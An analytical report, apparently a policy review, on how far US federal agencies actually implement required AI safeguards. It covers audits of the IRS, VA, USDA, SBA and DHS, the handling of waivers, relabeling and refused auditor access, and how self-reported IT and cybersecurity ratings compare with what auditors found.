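More than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's AI inventory did not explain how the AI was meant to benefit the agency. The inventory also omitted several tools that IRS officials said contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. Several bodies oversaw individual AI projects, but none was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency.

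The staffing figures are more worrying for safeguards. The research group that runs much of the IRS's AI work told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full or part time. The IRS still planned to use more AI, but it had neither identified the skills it needed nor written a plan to fill the gaps. It agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, but by December 2025 it had implemented only two of the 16 it received in three earlier GAO reports on its audit selection and tax gap work, including its use of AI.

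*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Managers and data scientists told TIGTA that they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI. TIGTA then looked for records of that work in the impact assessments of five AI uses. One had documents describing numerous test procedures, while the other four had no testing documentation.

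TIGTA accepted that staff had been doing the checks. If so, these four uses had real safeguards but poor paperwork. However, the evidence for the checks is what staff said in interviews, so nobody outside the team can tell how thorough they were. Managers acknowledged that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but had not made record-keeping a priority.

Missing records are a more serious problem when an agency loses staff. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found the cuts happened fast and the IRS lost many experienced employees, even though total headcount was in line with past levels. If a data scientist who tested a model leaves without writing down the method, the remaining staff cannot repeat the test or know what it missed.

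The IRS agreed with TIGTA and said it had already adopted standard procedures for checking data. It planned to complete impact assessments of the high-impact AI it was already using by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for documenting the minimum practices.

An agency can also monitor a system every day and learn little from it. Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, reported on another TIGTA review, which found that the IRS's performance data for its chatbots was unreliable. The IRS was collecting data, as a monitoring rule would require, but could not rely on it to judge whether the chatbots worked.

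### Chat tools in veterans' care

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets clinical staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' health information. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG) began reviewing the tools in October 2025 and finished the interviews in February 2026. Partway through the review, the inspectors found the situation serious enough to send a warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (VHA is the Veterans Health Administration, which runs VA's hospitals.) The final report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June.

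VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI, and it had authorized both tools without coordinating with VA's National Center for Patient Safety, according to *VA's AI Tools Lack Patient Safety Oversight, Watchdog Warns*, an article on Military.com. TechTarget adds that VA had no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical care and documentation.

VA could not calculate an error rate because it had neither a reliable count of mistakes nor a count of uses. The inspector general described a potential risk to patients rather than a documented injury, but an absence of reported injuries would be little evidence of safety in a system that was not set up to record them.

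Part of the problem was how VA classified its tools, which TechTarget describes as inconsistent. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a blog post and therefore a weak source, reports that VA compared the chat tools to search engines while staff were using them to draft clinical notes. A search engine would not normally need an impact assessment, but there is a much stronger case for assessing a tool that writes part of a patient's record, because other clinicians will rely on what it wrote.

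VA seems to have handled some other AI more carefully. The inspector general recommended that VA manage the chat tools' risks consistently with its approach to other high-impact tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Report Highlights Governance Issues With AI Chat Tools*. *OIG Report Flags Patient Safety Risks in VA’s Use of Generative AI* (Bordoloi, 2026) contrasts the chat tools with VA's pilot of Ambient AI Scribe, a type of software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. This comparison is the closest any of these audits comes to a favorable finding about safeguards on a particular type of AI, but it does not prove that the safeguards worked. It suggests that VA had a suitable process and had not applied it to two widely available tools.

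The Under Secretary for Health, who heads VHA, agreed with all three recommendations and promised guidance on clinical use of the chat tools and a process for checking their quality. In response to the January warning, VA's AI officials had also begun talking more with the patient safety center, and VA had worked with the Defense Health Agency so that staff could report AI-related events through an existing patient safety system. This reporting channel could become an operating safeguard, and an auditor could test it by examining the reports and how VA responds to them.

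### Lessons from AI purchases

Agencies buy much of their AI, so some safeguards depend on what the contract allows. An agency that has not secured the right to test a product or see the relevant data may struggle to do either later. In M-25-22, its purchasing memo, OMB tells agencies to share what they learn through an online repository that GSA develops.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases selected for variety, with four each at the Defense Department and DHS, three at VA and two at GSA. Auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to early 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. All four agencies, including GSA, which was responsible for developing the repository, told GAO that they were not prepared to share lessons through it because their own policies did not require anyone to collect them.

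The finding concerns the agencies' readiness to share, and GAO did not judge whether the 13 systems worked. Blaming the individual buyers would also be unfair, since all the contracts predate M-25-22, which OMB issued in April 2025. But GSA could meet its duty to develop a repository while other agencies had nothing organized to put in it. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. The next auditor should check whether the repository contains lessons and whether buyers have written contracts differently because of them.

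### A late start at the Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA) passed GAO's 2023 audit partly by reporting that it had no AI. It published its first AI inventory in March 2026, two months late. That September, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reported the findings of SBA's inspector general. SBA had taken "initial steps", but it had no finished AI strategy, no generative AI policy and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and its AI governance board had never met.

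The inspector general also looked at a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which SBA had left out of its inventory. SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for the work, which contract documents called a fraud prevention pilot. The inspector general thought the model met OMB's definition of high-impact AI because it could flag people's loans as fraudulent, but SBA managers disagreed. OMB exempts limited pilots from the minimum practices, so SBA might not have had to follow all seven even if it had accepted the label. Because SBA had no classification process, nobody had worked through the question systematically.

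SBA agreed with all six recommendations, and its inspector general marked them "resolved" but said it would close them only when it had evidence that SBA had done the work. The Defense Department's inspector general makes a similar distinction in a 2024 evaluation of how CDAO governs and buys AI. That office calls a recommendation resolved when managers have agreed to carry it out or have proposed suitable action, and closed once it has verified the action.

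### Why the safeguards were missing

Auditors usually look for the cause of a shortfall so that they can recommend a remedy. They and the agencies' officials gave several:

| Cause | Where it arose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed put before controls | USDA; VA's chat tools | The USDA inspector general's conclusion; FedScoop's reading of the VA review |
| Too few skilled staff | IRS; Defense | 63 departures; seven of ten posts vacant |
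| Too little money | Defense; VA | The departments' own accounts |
| Unclear ownership | IRS; Defense; VA | No agency-wide manager; a council without a charter; a safety center left out |
| No written duty to do the work | AI purchases; IRS data checks | Officials' explanations; no standard procedures |

USDA's inspector general blamed an implementation process that "prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance controls." This is plausible, but the report offers little direct evidence for it. President Trump's order and M-25-21 pushed agencies to adopt AI faster, but both date from 2025. The 73 unauthorized uses were already in the 2024 inventory, and the duty to authorize systems is more than a decade old. The 2025 push may have delayed the fix, but it cannot have caused USDA to launch these systems without authorization.

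Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at USDA, later gave a different explanation at a conference in October 2026. He said that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas would let AI agents work unattended only with minimal privileges, a strong risk management framework and a well-defended network. These conditions are sensible, but USDA's inspector general had found five months earlier that the department had not adequately assessed the risks of its AI. Rojas was giving a personal view and did not single out high-impact AI, for which human oversight is mandatory.

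Priorities and resources are hard to separate, because managers who are short of staff must choose which work to drop. FedScoop linked the weak oversight at VA to the department's efforts to remove barriers to innovation, in line with OMB's 2025 memo. VA had told GAO that it struggled with federal AI policies, technical resources, budgets and hiring, and both explanations could be true. The Defense Department said it needed more money to finish defining its AI workforce, a step GAO had recommended and that was still open in September 2025.

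Unclear ownership is the best-supported cause at VA, because the department already had a center for patient safety but did not involve it. The two sides would not have needed more money to start talking, and they talked more once the inspector general intervened. Ownership also mattered at the Defense Department, where the council's members had no charter specifying who should call a meeting.

The auditors report no evidence of deliberate box-ticking, in which officials produce the required item to look compliant while knowing that the safeguard does not operate. Such evidence would have to show what officials knew, for example an email admitting that a test never happened, alongside a report to OMB that it had. Officials mostly admitted the gaps when asked: USDA officials had written no AI policies, CDAO officials had let the council lapse, and IRS officials had not made records a priority.

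Such admissions do not prove good faith, since they came only after auditors asked. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would also predict USDA's record of meeting its public duties and missing its internal ones, but the theory does not require anyone to lie. Staff may meet the public deadlines first because others will notice those, and then run out of time. The IRS managers chose to put other work ahead of records, which is neglect but not pretense. SBA's fraud pilot invites more suspicion, because omitting it from the inventory and denying that it was high-impact both spared the agency work. Still, managers argued their position openly to the inspector general, and the same facts would fit an honest disagreement about the definition.

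Agencies can fix unclear ownership or a missing instruction with a document, so a charter for the Defense council and new purchasing policies are reasonable places to start. A shortage of skilled people is harder to fix. USDA's planned rule will require an impact assessment for every AI use, and the agency will need people to carry out those assessments. The Defense Department agreed to address its Responsible AI staffing, but CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was restructuring.

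## Accounting for waivers, reclassification, repeal and refused access

An auditor can test a safeguard only if the agency is still required to have it and will share the records. A president can repeal the order behind a requirement. An agency can waive the requirement for a particular system, decide that the system falls outside it, or decline to answer an auditor's questions. Each of these can remove requirements from the count before anyone tests them, so a reported completion rate can rise without any agency doing more work.

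### Deadlines that never arrived

Deadlines in EO 14110 ran up to 540 days, so the last ones would have fallen on April 22, 2025. President Trump rescinded the order 448 days after it was issued, on January 20. An agency that had not finished tasks due after that date had missed no deadline, and the order no longer required it to finish them.

The completion rate depends heavily on whether it includes tasks that repeal ended. The White House reported in October 2024 that agencies had completed every action due in the first year, more than 100, while Stanford HAI counted 150 requirements in the whole order. If every White House claim was true and agencies finished nothing afterward, they completed 100 percent of the actions due by then but only about two-thirds of the order. The second figure is rough because the two sources define a requirement differently. A reviewer should give both rates,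 or at least list the tasks that repeal ended separately from those that agencies failed to do.

Under OMB's M-24-10, agencies had to apply the minimum practices by December 1, 2024 or stop using the AI. An agency could request up to one more year for a particular use that could not feasibly comply in time, but it had to explain the delay, describe its precautions in the meantime and give a plan for complying. *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, an article by BABL AI, which sells AI audits, reports that OMB granted extensions for 206 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the 2024 inventory had 351 uses that agencies labeled as affecting rights or safety, so more than half of these may have had an extension. OMB can also move a deadline by replacing the memo that sets it.

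The extensions would have run out by December 2025, and OMB had ruled out renewing them. But in April 2025 OMB replaced the memo and set a new deadline of April 3, 2026, 16 months after the original deadline. An auditor who checked in January 2026 would have found no overdue safeguards, even at an agency that had made no progress since 2024.

### What the new memo kept and dropped

The two memos require much the same kinds of safeguards, but they differ in how much an agency has to do:

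| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Match real conditions as closely as possible | Reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Risks and benefits | Do not use AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Analyze costs and benefits; an official signs to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Human review and new tests at least once a year | Periodic human review where feasible, at no set interval |
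| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups; reduce them or stop | Document possible effects on civil rights; monitor for violations of law |
| Notice | Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | No such duty |
| Opting out | Offer a human alternative where practicable | No such duty |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate |

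The last four rows of the older memo applied only to AI that affected people's rights. The newer memo is easier to satisfy in most respects, but it is firmer in requiring a signature, which gives an auditor a named person to question. An agency that failed in 2024 only because it offered no way to opt out could pass in 2026 without changing anything. Comparing pass rates under the two memos would therefore be misleading unless the reviewer included only the practices that appear in both.

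### Waiving a practice or changing the label

Under the Executive Office of the President's M-25-21, only an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum practice, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the particular system, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The agency must tell OMB within 30 days, recertify the waiver every year and publish a summary. The Biden administration's M-24-10 stated the same two grounds in the same words, although Langevin calls the M-25-21 standard more permissive.

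OMB's reporting instructions set a deadline of April 3, 2026 for the public summaries. They also require an agency that lawfully keeps AI uses off its public inventory to publish how many of those uses have a waiver and how many practices it has waived for each.

Reclassifying a system takes less work than waiving a requirement. An official must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, but doesn't have to assess the system's specific risks or renew the decision each year. Under M-24-10, Chief AI Officers had to report these decisions to OMB within 30 days, with evidence. They now have to provide this information only if OMB asks, but agencies must still publish a summary of each decision.

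The presumption is also weak because M-25-21's list covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, the same test that makes AI high-impact. An official who thinks a system is not a principal basis can therefore argue that the presumption never applied. In 2024, according to Brookings, agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that whether AI is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell" and that asking whether it is part of the decision process would be much easier. Her test would be clearer, but it could bring in trivial uses, such as software that formats a case file.

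In the 2025 inventories, agencies labeled 445 uses high-impact and another 110 "presumed high-impact but determined not." Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* counts 49 of those 110 at DHS, along with 55 uses that the department accepted as high-impact. DHS therefore made nearly half of the determinations that a presumed high-impact use was not high-impact, though it reported only 7 percent of all uses. Other agencies made 61 such determinations and labeled 390 uses high-impact. Part of the difference must come from the kind of work DHS does, since OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes many in law enforcement and immigration. Other agencies may also have marked listed uses simply as "not high-impact", in which case DHS would look worse because it reported more openly.

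Brookings tracked individual systems by matching more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses that had not been flagged in 2024 were labeled high-impact in 2025. Agencies mostly kept their labels for the matched uses, but Brookings could not match every system.

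Waivers are much rarer. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Energy Department was one of the only agencies using one, to waive independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Energy also classified the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need the waiver. Langevin lists existing waivers at DHS and GSA as undisclosed, so there is no reliable total. It is unsurprising that waivers are rare, because relabeling a system lets an official avoid all seven minimum practices with less paperwork than waiving one of them.

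### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April 3 deadline and compared their answers with their inventories. Some had finished the work. Others had changed the status of a system, or had not shown that they were done:

| Change or gap | Examples | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| New label | Energy: two Microsoft and Copilot tools; EPA: a records system | Did the use change, or only the label? |
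| New status | VA: four uses retired or moved back to "pre-deployment"; State: one pilot retired | Have staff stopped using them? |
| Unfinished practices | NASA: monitoring and independent review of its one high-impact use | Is anyone still using it? |
| No public update | Commerce, DHS, Health and Human Services, Justice, Transportation | Did the agency finish without updating the file? |

Several of these changes may be what OMB intended. An agency that switches off AI because it lacks safeguards has complied with the memo. VA also completed the nine safeguard fields for the 90 high-impact uses it kept running. Energy may have been too cautious when it first labeled a general office assistant high-impact. DHS had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, although Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse missing a deadline the department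 had known about for a year.

A reviewer can catch such changes by saving a copy of the inventory before the deadline and later checking whether each high-impact entry was safeguarded, waived, relabeled, retired, moved to a pilot or missing. A reviewer who looks only at the later file will leave relabeled and retired systems out of both the number that passed and the total. OMB's instructions help by requiring agencies to list a retired use for one more year and never reuse its identification number. But Brookings found that some agencies do not keep such numbers, which makes renamed systems hard to trace.

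An inventory answer can also exempt a system from a single practice without a formal waiver. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data, shows 34 high-impact uses where agencies marked an appeal process as not applicable. One answer it lists is "Appeal Precluded by Law". That could be correct, but the reviewer should ask which law precludes the appeal.

### ELITE: address software or a targeting tool

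ELITE, the Palantir tool that ICE uses to find people's addresses, is one of the uses that DHS presumed high-impact and then exempted. ICE has used it since June 2025, according to its inventory entry, DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. The tool uses large language models to pull addresses from warrants, criminal records and other documents that are slow to read, and deportation officers use the results as leads.

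DHS gives two reasons for the exemption. It states that the AI's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format). It adds that officers check the outputs and make enforcement decisions only after a full investigation, so the AI is not a principal basis for those decisions.

Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, compare this description of ELITE with other accounts. The news site 404 Media reported from internal ICE material that the tool can map potential deportation targets, compile a dossier on each person and score how likely an address is to be current. Later reporting and officers' sworn testimony indicate that ICE also uses it to find "target rich" areas. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that DHS's appeal to human review rests on a fallacy.

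The critics have the better case on human review, because AI can be high-impact under M-25-21 with or without human oversight. The department's argument about outputs is stronger, because the memo applies only to the functions of a system that use or rely on AI. If language models only extract addresses and ordinary software does the rest, DHS could be right that the AI is not high-impact, even if its critics are right about the app as a whole.

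Even so, a map or a score built from AI-extracted addresses arguably relies on AI. Under the memo, the output also need only be *a* principal basis for an action, not the only one. The address could easily qualify when officers are choosing which house to visit. DHS's entry describes the outputs as "enriched leads" in one place and only as address data in another.

Public evidence does not settle the question, but an auditor could if given the written notice to the Chief AI Officer, a diagram showing which features use the extracted addresses, and a sample of leads with the officers' checks. Planting known wrong addresses in a test and counting how many the officers caught would be especially useful. If they missed most of them, human review would be a poor reason for the exemption.

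The label also affects what the public can learn. DHS had to answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals for Mobile Fortify, which it labeled high-impact, but not for ELITE. A compliance rate for high-impact AI would include Mobile Fortify's gaps and leave ELITE out.

Other safeguards for ELITE seem weak. Loftus (2026) reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment for the app. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app comes standard on deportation officers' phones, and one officer said that new hires could use it before their background checks were complete. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus.

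### The 2026 DHS waiver clause

The DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 goes further than OMB's waiver rule by letting the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the list of prohibited uses. One prohibited use is improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of people. Wilkinson points out that ICE awarded a $125 million contract that same month for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people.

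Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer can lift a prohibition without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without telling Congress or the public, and with no expiration date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thought any competent officer could write a justification explaining away conflicts with other policies.

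Wilkinson's article contains no explanation from DHS for the clause. An ICE spokesperson said that the agency's use of AI is subject to governance and reporting rules, and that ICE would check any AI used under the contract against the directive. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. DHS could reasonably argue that it cannot foresee every emergency and that an internal rule must allow some exceptions.

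Because of that limit, the clause should not let DHS skip OMB's minimum practices without the risk assessment and the 30-day report. It mainly affects the rules DHS added itself. If Bowman's reading is right, a waiver of one of those rules may leave no public trace, and an auditor who asks only for the waivers DHS reported to OMB would miss it. The auditor should also ask for every waiver granted under the directive, or a written statement that there are none.

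### When officials decline to answer

While GAO was compiling its 2025 list of 94 AI requirements, officials at OMB and OSTP declined to meet its auditors, though OSTP sent written comments. This probably did little harm to the list, which GAO drew from public laws and memos, but a similar refusal would do much more harm to an audit of how OMB reviews waivers, because OMB holds those records. Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, said "That's not happening" of the meetings GAO used to have with OMB, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*.

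Agencies refused much more in GAO's audits of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in 2025 to modernize technology and cut waste. These audits concerned access to data rather than AI rules. But Brookings notes that the AI inventories do not account for AI deployed through DOGE, so GAO's questions were one of the few ways outsiders could learn what DOGE's teams were doing.

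*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) describes an 18-month audit of DOGE teams at six agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Education Department gave partial answers, citing lawsuits or the nature of the information. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member. The Small Business Administration and VA did not respond to requests about access to their systems.

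GAO replied that it had ample authority and had routinely obtained and protected this kind of information. It established that the teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies, but did not establish how much access they had. It concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the six agencies had the necessary controls.

In another review, GAO asked the White House and 25 agencies about DOGE staff. NOTUS's *Congress' Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* reports that nine agencies gave details on about 60 people and ten gave nothing. GAO identified nearly 150 others from court filings and public information. White House officials told GAO that DOGE staff received the usual ethics training, but the officials did not supply the records. MeriTalk reports that GAO could not determine who had completed the training.

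Agencies also resisted GAO before 2025. In 2024, GAO complained that President Biden's Education Department had regularly delayed giving it information, and GAO needed help from members of Congress to get the information.

In January 2025, Trump dismissed roughly seventeen inspectors general, including those at USDA, VA, the Defense Department and the Small Business Administration. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for such removals. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that Trump had broken this law, but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The offices at USDA, VA and the Small Business Administration still published some of the most critical audits of federal AI in 2026, so the removals did not stop this work. The removals may have discouraged other audits, which would be hard for an outsider to detect.

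### What a refusal proves

A refusal does not prove that an agency broke a rule, since the withheld records could show either a violation or none. When GAO did get access to records about DOGE, its findings were mixed. At the Treasury Department, GAO found that a DOGE employee had sent payment information to another agency without encrypting it or getting approval. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no DOGE access to the IT systems, though the Daily Herald notes that the review covered a limited period.

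When an agency refuses access, the auditor should record "could not determine" and keep the agency in the total. Suppose six of ten agencies show that they comply, one fails and three refuse access. The true compliance rate is between 60 and 90 percent. If the auditor drops the three, the reported rate is 86 percent, which is justified only if the agencies that refused comply about as often as the others.

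The reason for a refusal affects how suspicious the auditor should be. An agency's lawyers might advise silence during a lawsuit whatever the files contain, so that refusal is weak evidence about compliance. A refusal is more suspicious if the agency could easily produce the record, has shared it in past audits, and would be cleared by it if it were favorable.

Some requirements also put the burden of proof on the agency. M-25-21 requires agencies to document that they have applied the minimum practices. An agency that cannot produce these documents for an auditor entitled to see them has not shown that it complied, and would be graded "not implemented" on GAO's 2023 scale.

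## Estimating how often reported completion was substantive

Nobody has checked a random sample of the AI work that federal agencies report as finished, so there is no single rate for how often reported completion was substantive. The audits still allow a rough range, as long as each share is given with what the auditor counted. Two older programs, covering IT projects and cybersecurity, offer larger samples in which officials rate their own work and outsiders then rate it.

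### The AI audits side by side

The table groups the results by level of evidence. The auditors did not assign these levels themselves.

| Claim or duty | Checked by | Items checked | Level of evidence | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central offices met early duties under EO 14110 | GAO, 2024 | 13 requirements | Mostly document | 13 (100%) |
| Agencies finished the actions due within 180 days of EO 14110 | Stanford HAI, 2024 | 69 requirements | Document | 49 (71%) |
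| Agencies met every early AI duty that applied to them | GAO, 2023 | 22 agencies | Document | 10 (45%) |
| AI inventories contain the required information | GAO, 2023 | 20 inventories | Document | 5 (25%) |
| Agencies carried out GAO's recommendations within 19 months | GAO follow-up, 2025 | 35 recommendations | Document | 4 (11%) |
| New inventories fix the faults GAO found | GAO follow-up | 3 inventories | Document | 0 |
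| DHS publishes the AI uses it knows about | DHS inspector general, 2025 | About 133 uses | Accurate record | About 67 (50%) |
| A DHS cybersecurity tool follows GAO's AI practices | GAO, 2024 | 11 practices | Operating safeguard | 4 (36%) |
| IRS staff check the data behind their AI | Treasury tax inspector general, 2026 | 5 uses | Operating safeguard | 1 (20%) |
| USDA's AI has a security authorization | USDA inspector general, 2026 | 82 uses | Operating safeguard | 9 (11%) |

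The last two rows are weaker than their label suggests, because the inspectors looked for signatures and test records but did not test the systems. The DHS figure adds the 66 unlisted uses to the 67 on the public list, on the assumption that the auditors compared against that list.

The rows also differ in whether anyone had claimed success. The White House had claimed that all 69 actions in the Stanford row were complete, and IRS staff had told inspectors that they checked their data. The USDA row measures how often the department met a duty, whether or not it had claimed to.

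### Why the shares cannot be averaged

The unweighted average of five of these shares (for the 13 requirements, 22 agencies, 20 inventories, 35 recommendations and 82 AI uses) is 39 percent. Pooling the items gives 41 of 172, or 24 percent. The pooled figure is lower mainly because USDA listed many AI uses, which is a poor reason to lower an estimate for the whole government.

The compliance rate depends on whether agencies or requirements are counted, even within one audit. Under GAO's 2023 grades, 10 of 22 agencies (45 percent) complied fully. If each requirement is counted once for every agency it applied to, agencies met 72 of 86 (84 percent). The second rate is higher because an agency that met four of its five requirements still gets credit for those four.

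Some failures also appear twice. The 15 defective inventories in one row led to 15 of the 35 recommendations in another, and DHS contributes to at least five rows.

The hardest problem is how auditors chose what to review. GAO preferred requirements with a clear deliverable, which raises the shares at the document level. Inspectors general tend to look where they expect trouble, which lowers the shares for safeguards. Together, these habits could make compliance look much weaker in practice than on paper, even if agencies did equally well at both.

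### Whether the fall is real

The shares at the document level run from zero to 100 percent, a wider spread than any gap between levels. Comparing one row with another is therefore weak evidence. It is better to compare an easy item with a harder one inside the same audit, where the auditor and the agencies stay the same:

- In 2023 all 22 agencies had named a responsible official, and all 20 that needed an inventory had one. Five of those inventories were complete, and ten of 20 agencies had a plan for AI that broke the rules.
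- USDA published its inventory on schedule, but 9 of the 82 uses on it had an authorization.
- The IRS had impact assessments for all five AI uses that inspectors examined, and one of the five contained records of testing.

In all three, the easier item scored higher. Auditors' tendency to choose troubled agencies cannot explain this, because it would lower both numbers. So the finding of a drop stands despite the objections about units and overlap and most of the objection about selection, but the size of the drop remains unknown.

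Two doubts remain. First, two of the three requirements that USDA missed in OMB's 2025 memo were internal policies, which are also documents, so the gap is not simply between paper and practice. Second, auditors who work from records will find plans more easily than tests, so part of the fall may reflect weaker record-keeping, and only running the systems would show how much.

### Officials' risk ratings for IT projects

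In 2009, OMB launched the IT Dashboard, a public website that tracks the government's major IT projects. Each agency's chief information officer (CIO) rates every project from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk). Congress made these ratings a legal requirement in 2014.

For GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016), auditors made their own ratings of 95 projects that spent most of their budgets on development, across 15 agencies. They started from each project's risk register, the agency's list of what might go wrong, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. They then considered cost and schedule data and earlier audits. They compared their ratings with the CIOs' ratings for April 2015, the month the audit began, to limit the audit's influence on the CIOs' ratings.

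GAO's rating matched the CIO's 22 times. GAO saw more risk 60 times and less risk 13 times. Ten years later, in *IT Dashboard*, released in October 2026, GAO repeated the comparison on 53 projects. Its rating matched the CIO's 27 times, and it saw more risk 24 times and less risk twice. If a CIO's rating counts as holding up whenever GAO saw no more risk than the CIO did, 37 percent of the ratings held up in the first audit and 55 percent in the second.

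Some of the errors were large. GAO rated five projects high risk that their agencies had rated medium or lower, according to *GAO Finds Federal IT Risk Ratings Understated* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post on the full report. One of the five projects was Login.gov, the government's sign-in service.

Rating risk takes judgment, and GAO acknowledged in 2016 that a CIO could know more about a project than GAO's auditors did. The Defense Department, which accounted for 19 of the 60 understated ratings, told GAO that it treats all its major projects as inherently risky and rates each one relative to the rest. GAO intended its scores as a common basis for comparison and did not tell agencies to adopt its method.

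The direction of the errors is more informative than their number, though it also needs a correction. In 24 of the 26 disagreements in 2026, the CIO rated the project safer than GAO did. Chance would rarely produce such a lopsided result, but some of the imbalance would appear even if CIOs made honest mistakes at random, because they give most projects good marks and an auditor who disagrees with the best possible mark can only lower it. In an earlier check, CIOs at eight agencies had rated 198 of 244 projects low or moderately low risk.

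GAO also found more specific causes. In 2016, seven agencies rated projects on whether staff followed risk management procedures, such as keeping the risk log current and having a plan for each risk, without weighing the risks themselves. A project with serious risks could therefore score well. These ratings measured checklist compliance, but the public reads them as judgments of substance.

The other main cause was old data. Agencies had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings in the month GAO examined. In the later audit, 21 of 53 were overdue under the agencies' own schedules. The Department of Health and Human Services told GAO that layoffs in April 2025 had hit the responsible team during an update, according to Bureaucracy Times. An outdated rating can mislead without anyone being dishonest, because it may have been accurate a year earlier.

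In 2013, GAO judged 53 of 80 ratings, or 66 percent, consistent with the projects' risk. In the later samples, matches rose from 23 to 51 percent. These three results don't form a trend, because the 2013 review used a different method and the later samples followed different selection rules.

Bracken (2026) reported in *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says* that GAO made 17 recommendations to nine agencies. Commerce and Defense disagreed with theirs, and DHS disagreed with one on accuracy. OMB had announced in April 2026 that it would retire the Dashboard, which its CIO at the time called costly and inefficient. OMB plans a simpler replacement, but GAO's report gives no date for it.

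### Cybersecurity self-reports and inspectors' ratings

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), every agency reports security figures to OMB. Its inspector general, or an outside auditor if it has none, also rates its security program each year on a five-level maturity scale. At level 2, an agency has written policies but does not apply them consistently. At level 3, it applies them consistently, and at level 4 it also measures whether they work. A program normally needs level 4 to count as effective.

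In January 2024 GAO published both self-reported figures and inspector general ratings for 23 large civilian agencies in fiscal year 2022. The agencies reported that officials had authorized 95 percent of their 6,218 systems to operate. Inspectors general rated eight of the 23 agencies' programs (35 percent) effective, and no more than eight in any of the previous five years.

The two figures measure different things, since an agency can authorize every system and still run a weak program. The agencies' own answers to harder questions are a closer comparison:

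| What agencies reported for fiscal year 2022 | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| An official has authorized the system | 95% |
| Users need more than a password | 85% |
| Staff have tested the plan for responding to an incident | 76% |
| Automated tests have checked whether the security controls work | 20% |
| A "red team" has simulated an attack on the system | 5% |

The last two rows are not compliance rates, because not every system needs a simulated attack and staff may test controls by hand. Still, officials had signed off on nearly all these systems, and far fewer had been through an automated test of the controls the officials were signing for. Auditors did not choose the systems, so the pattern can't come from auditors picking ones they expected to have problems.

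The 95 percent also looks odd beside the 11 percent for USDA's AI. One likely reason is that agencies count only the systems they track, which leaves out much of what they never reviewed. USDA's 73 unauthorized AI uses, for example, were missing from the database where it keeps its authorizations. An agency can therefore report a high rate in good faith and still have many systems without authorization.

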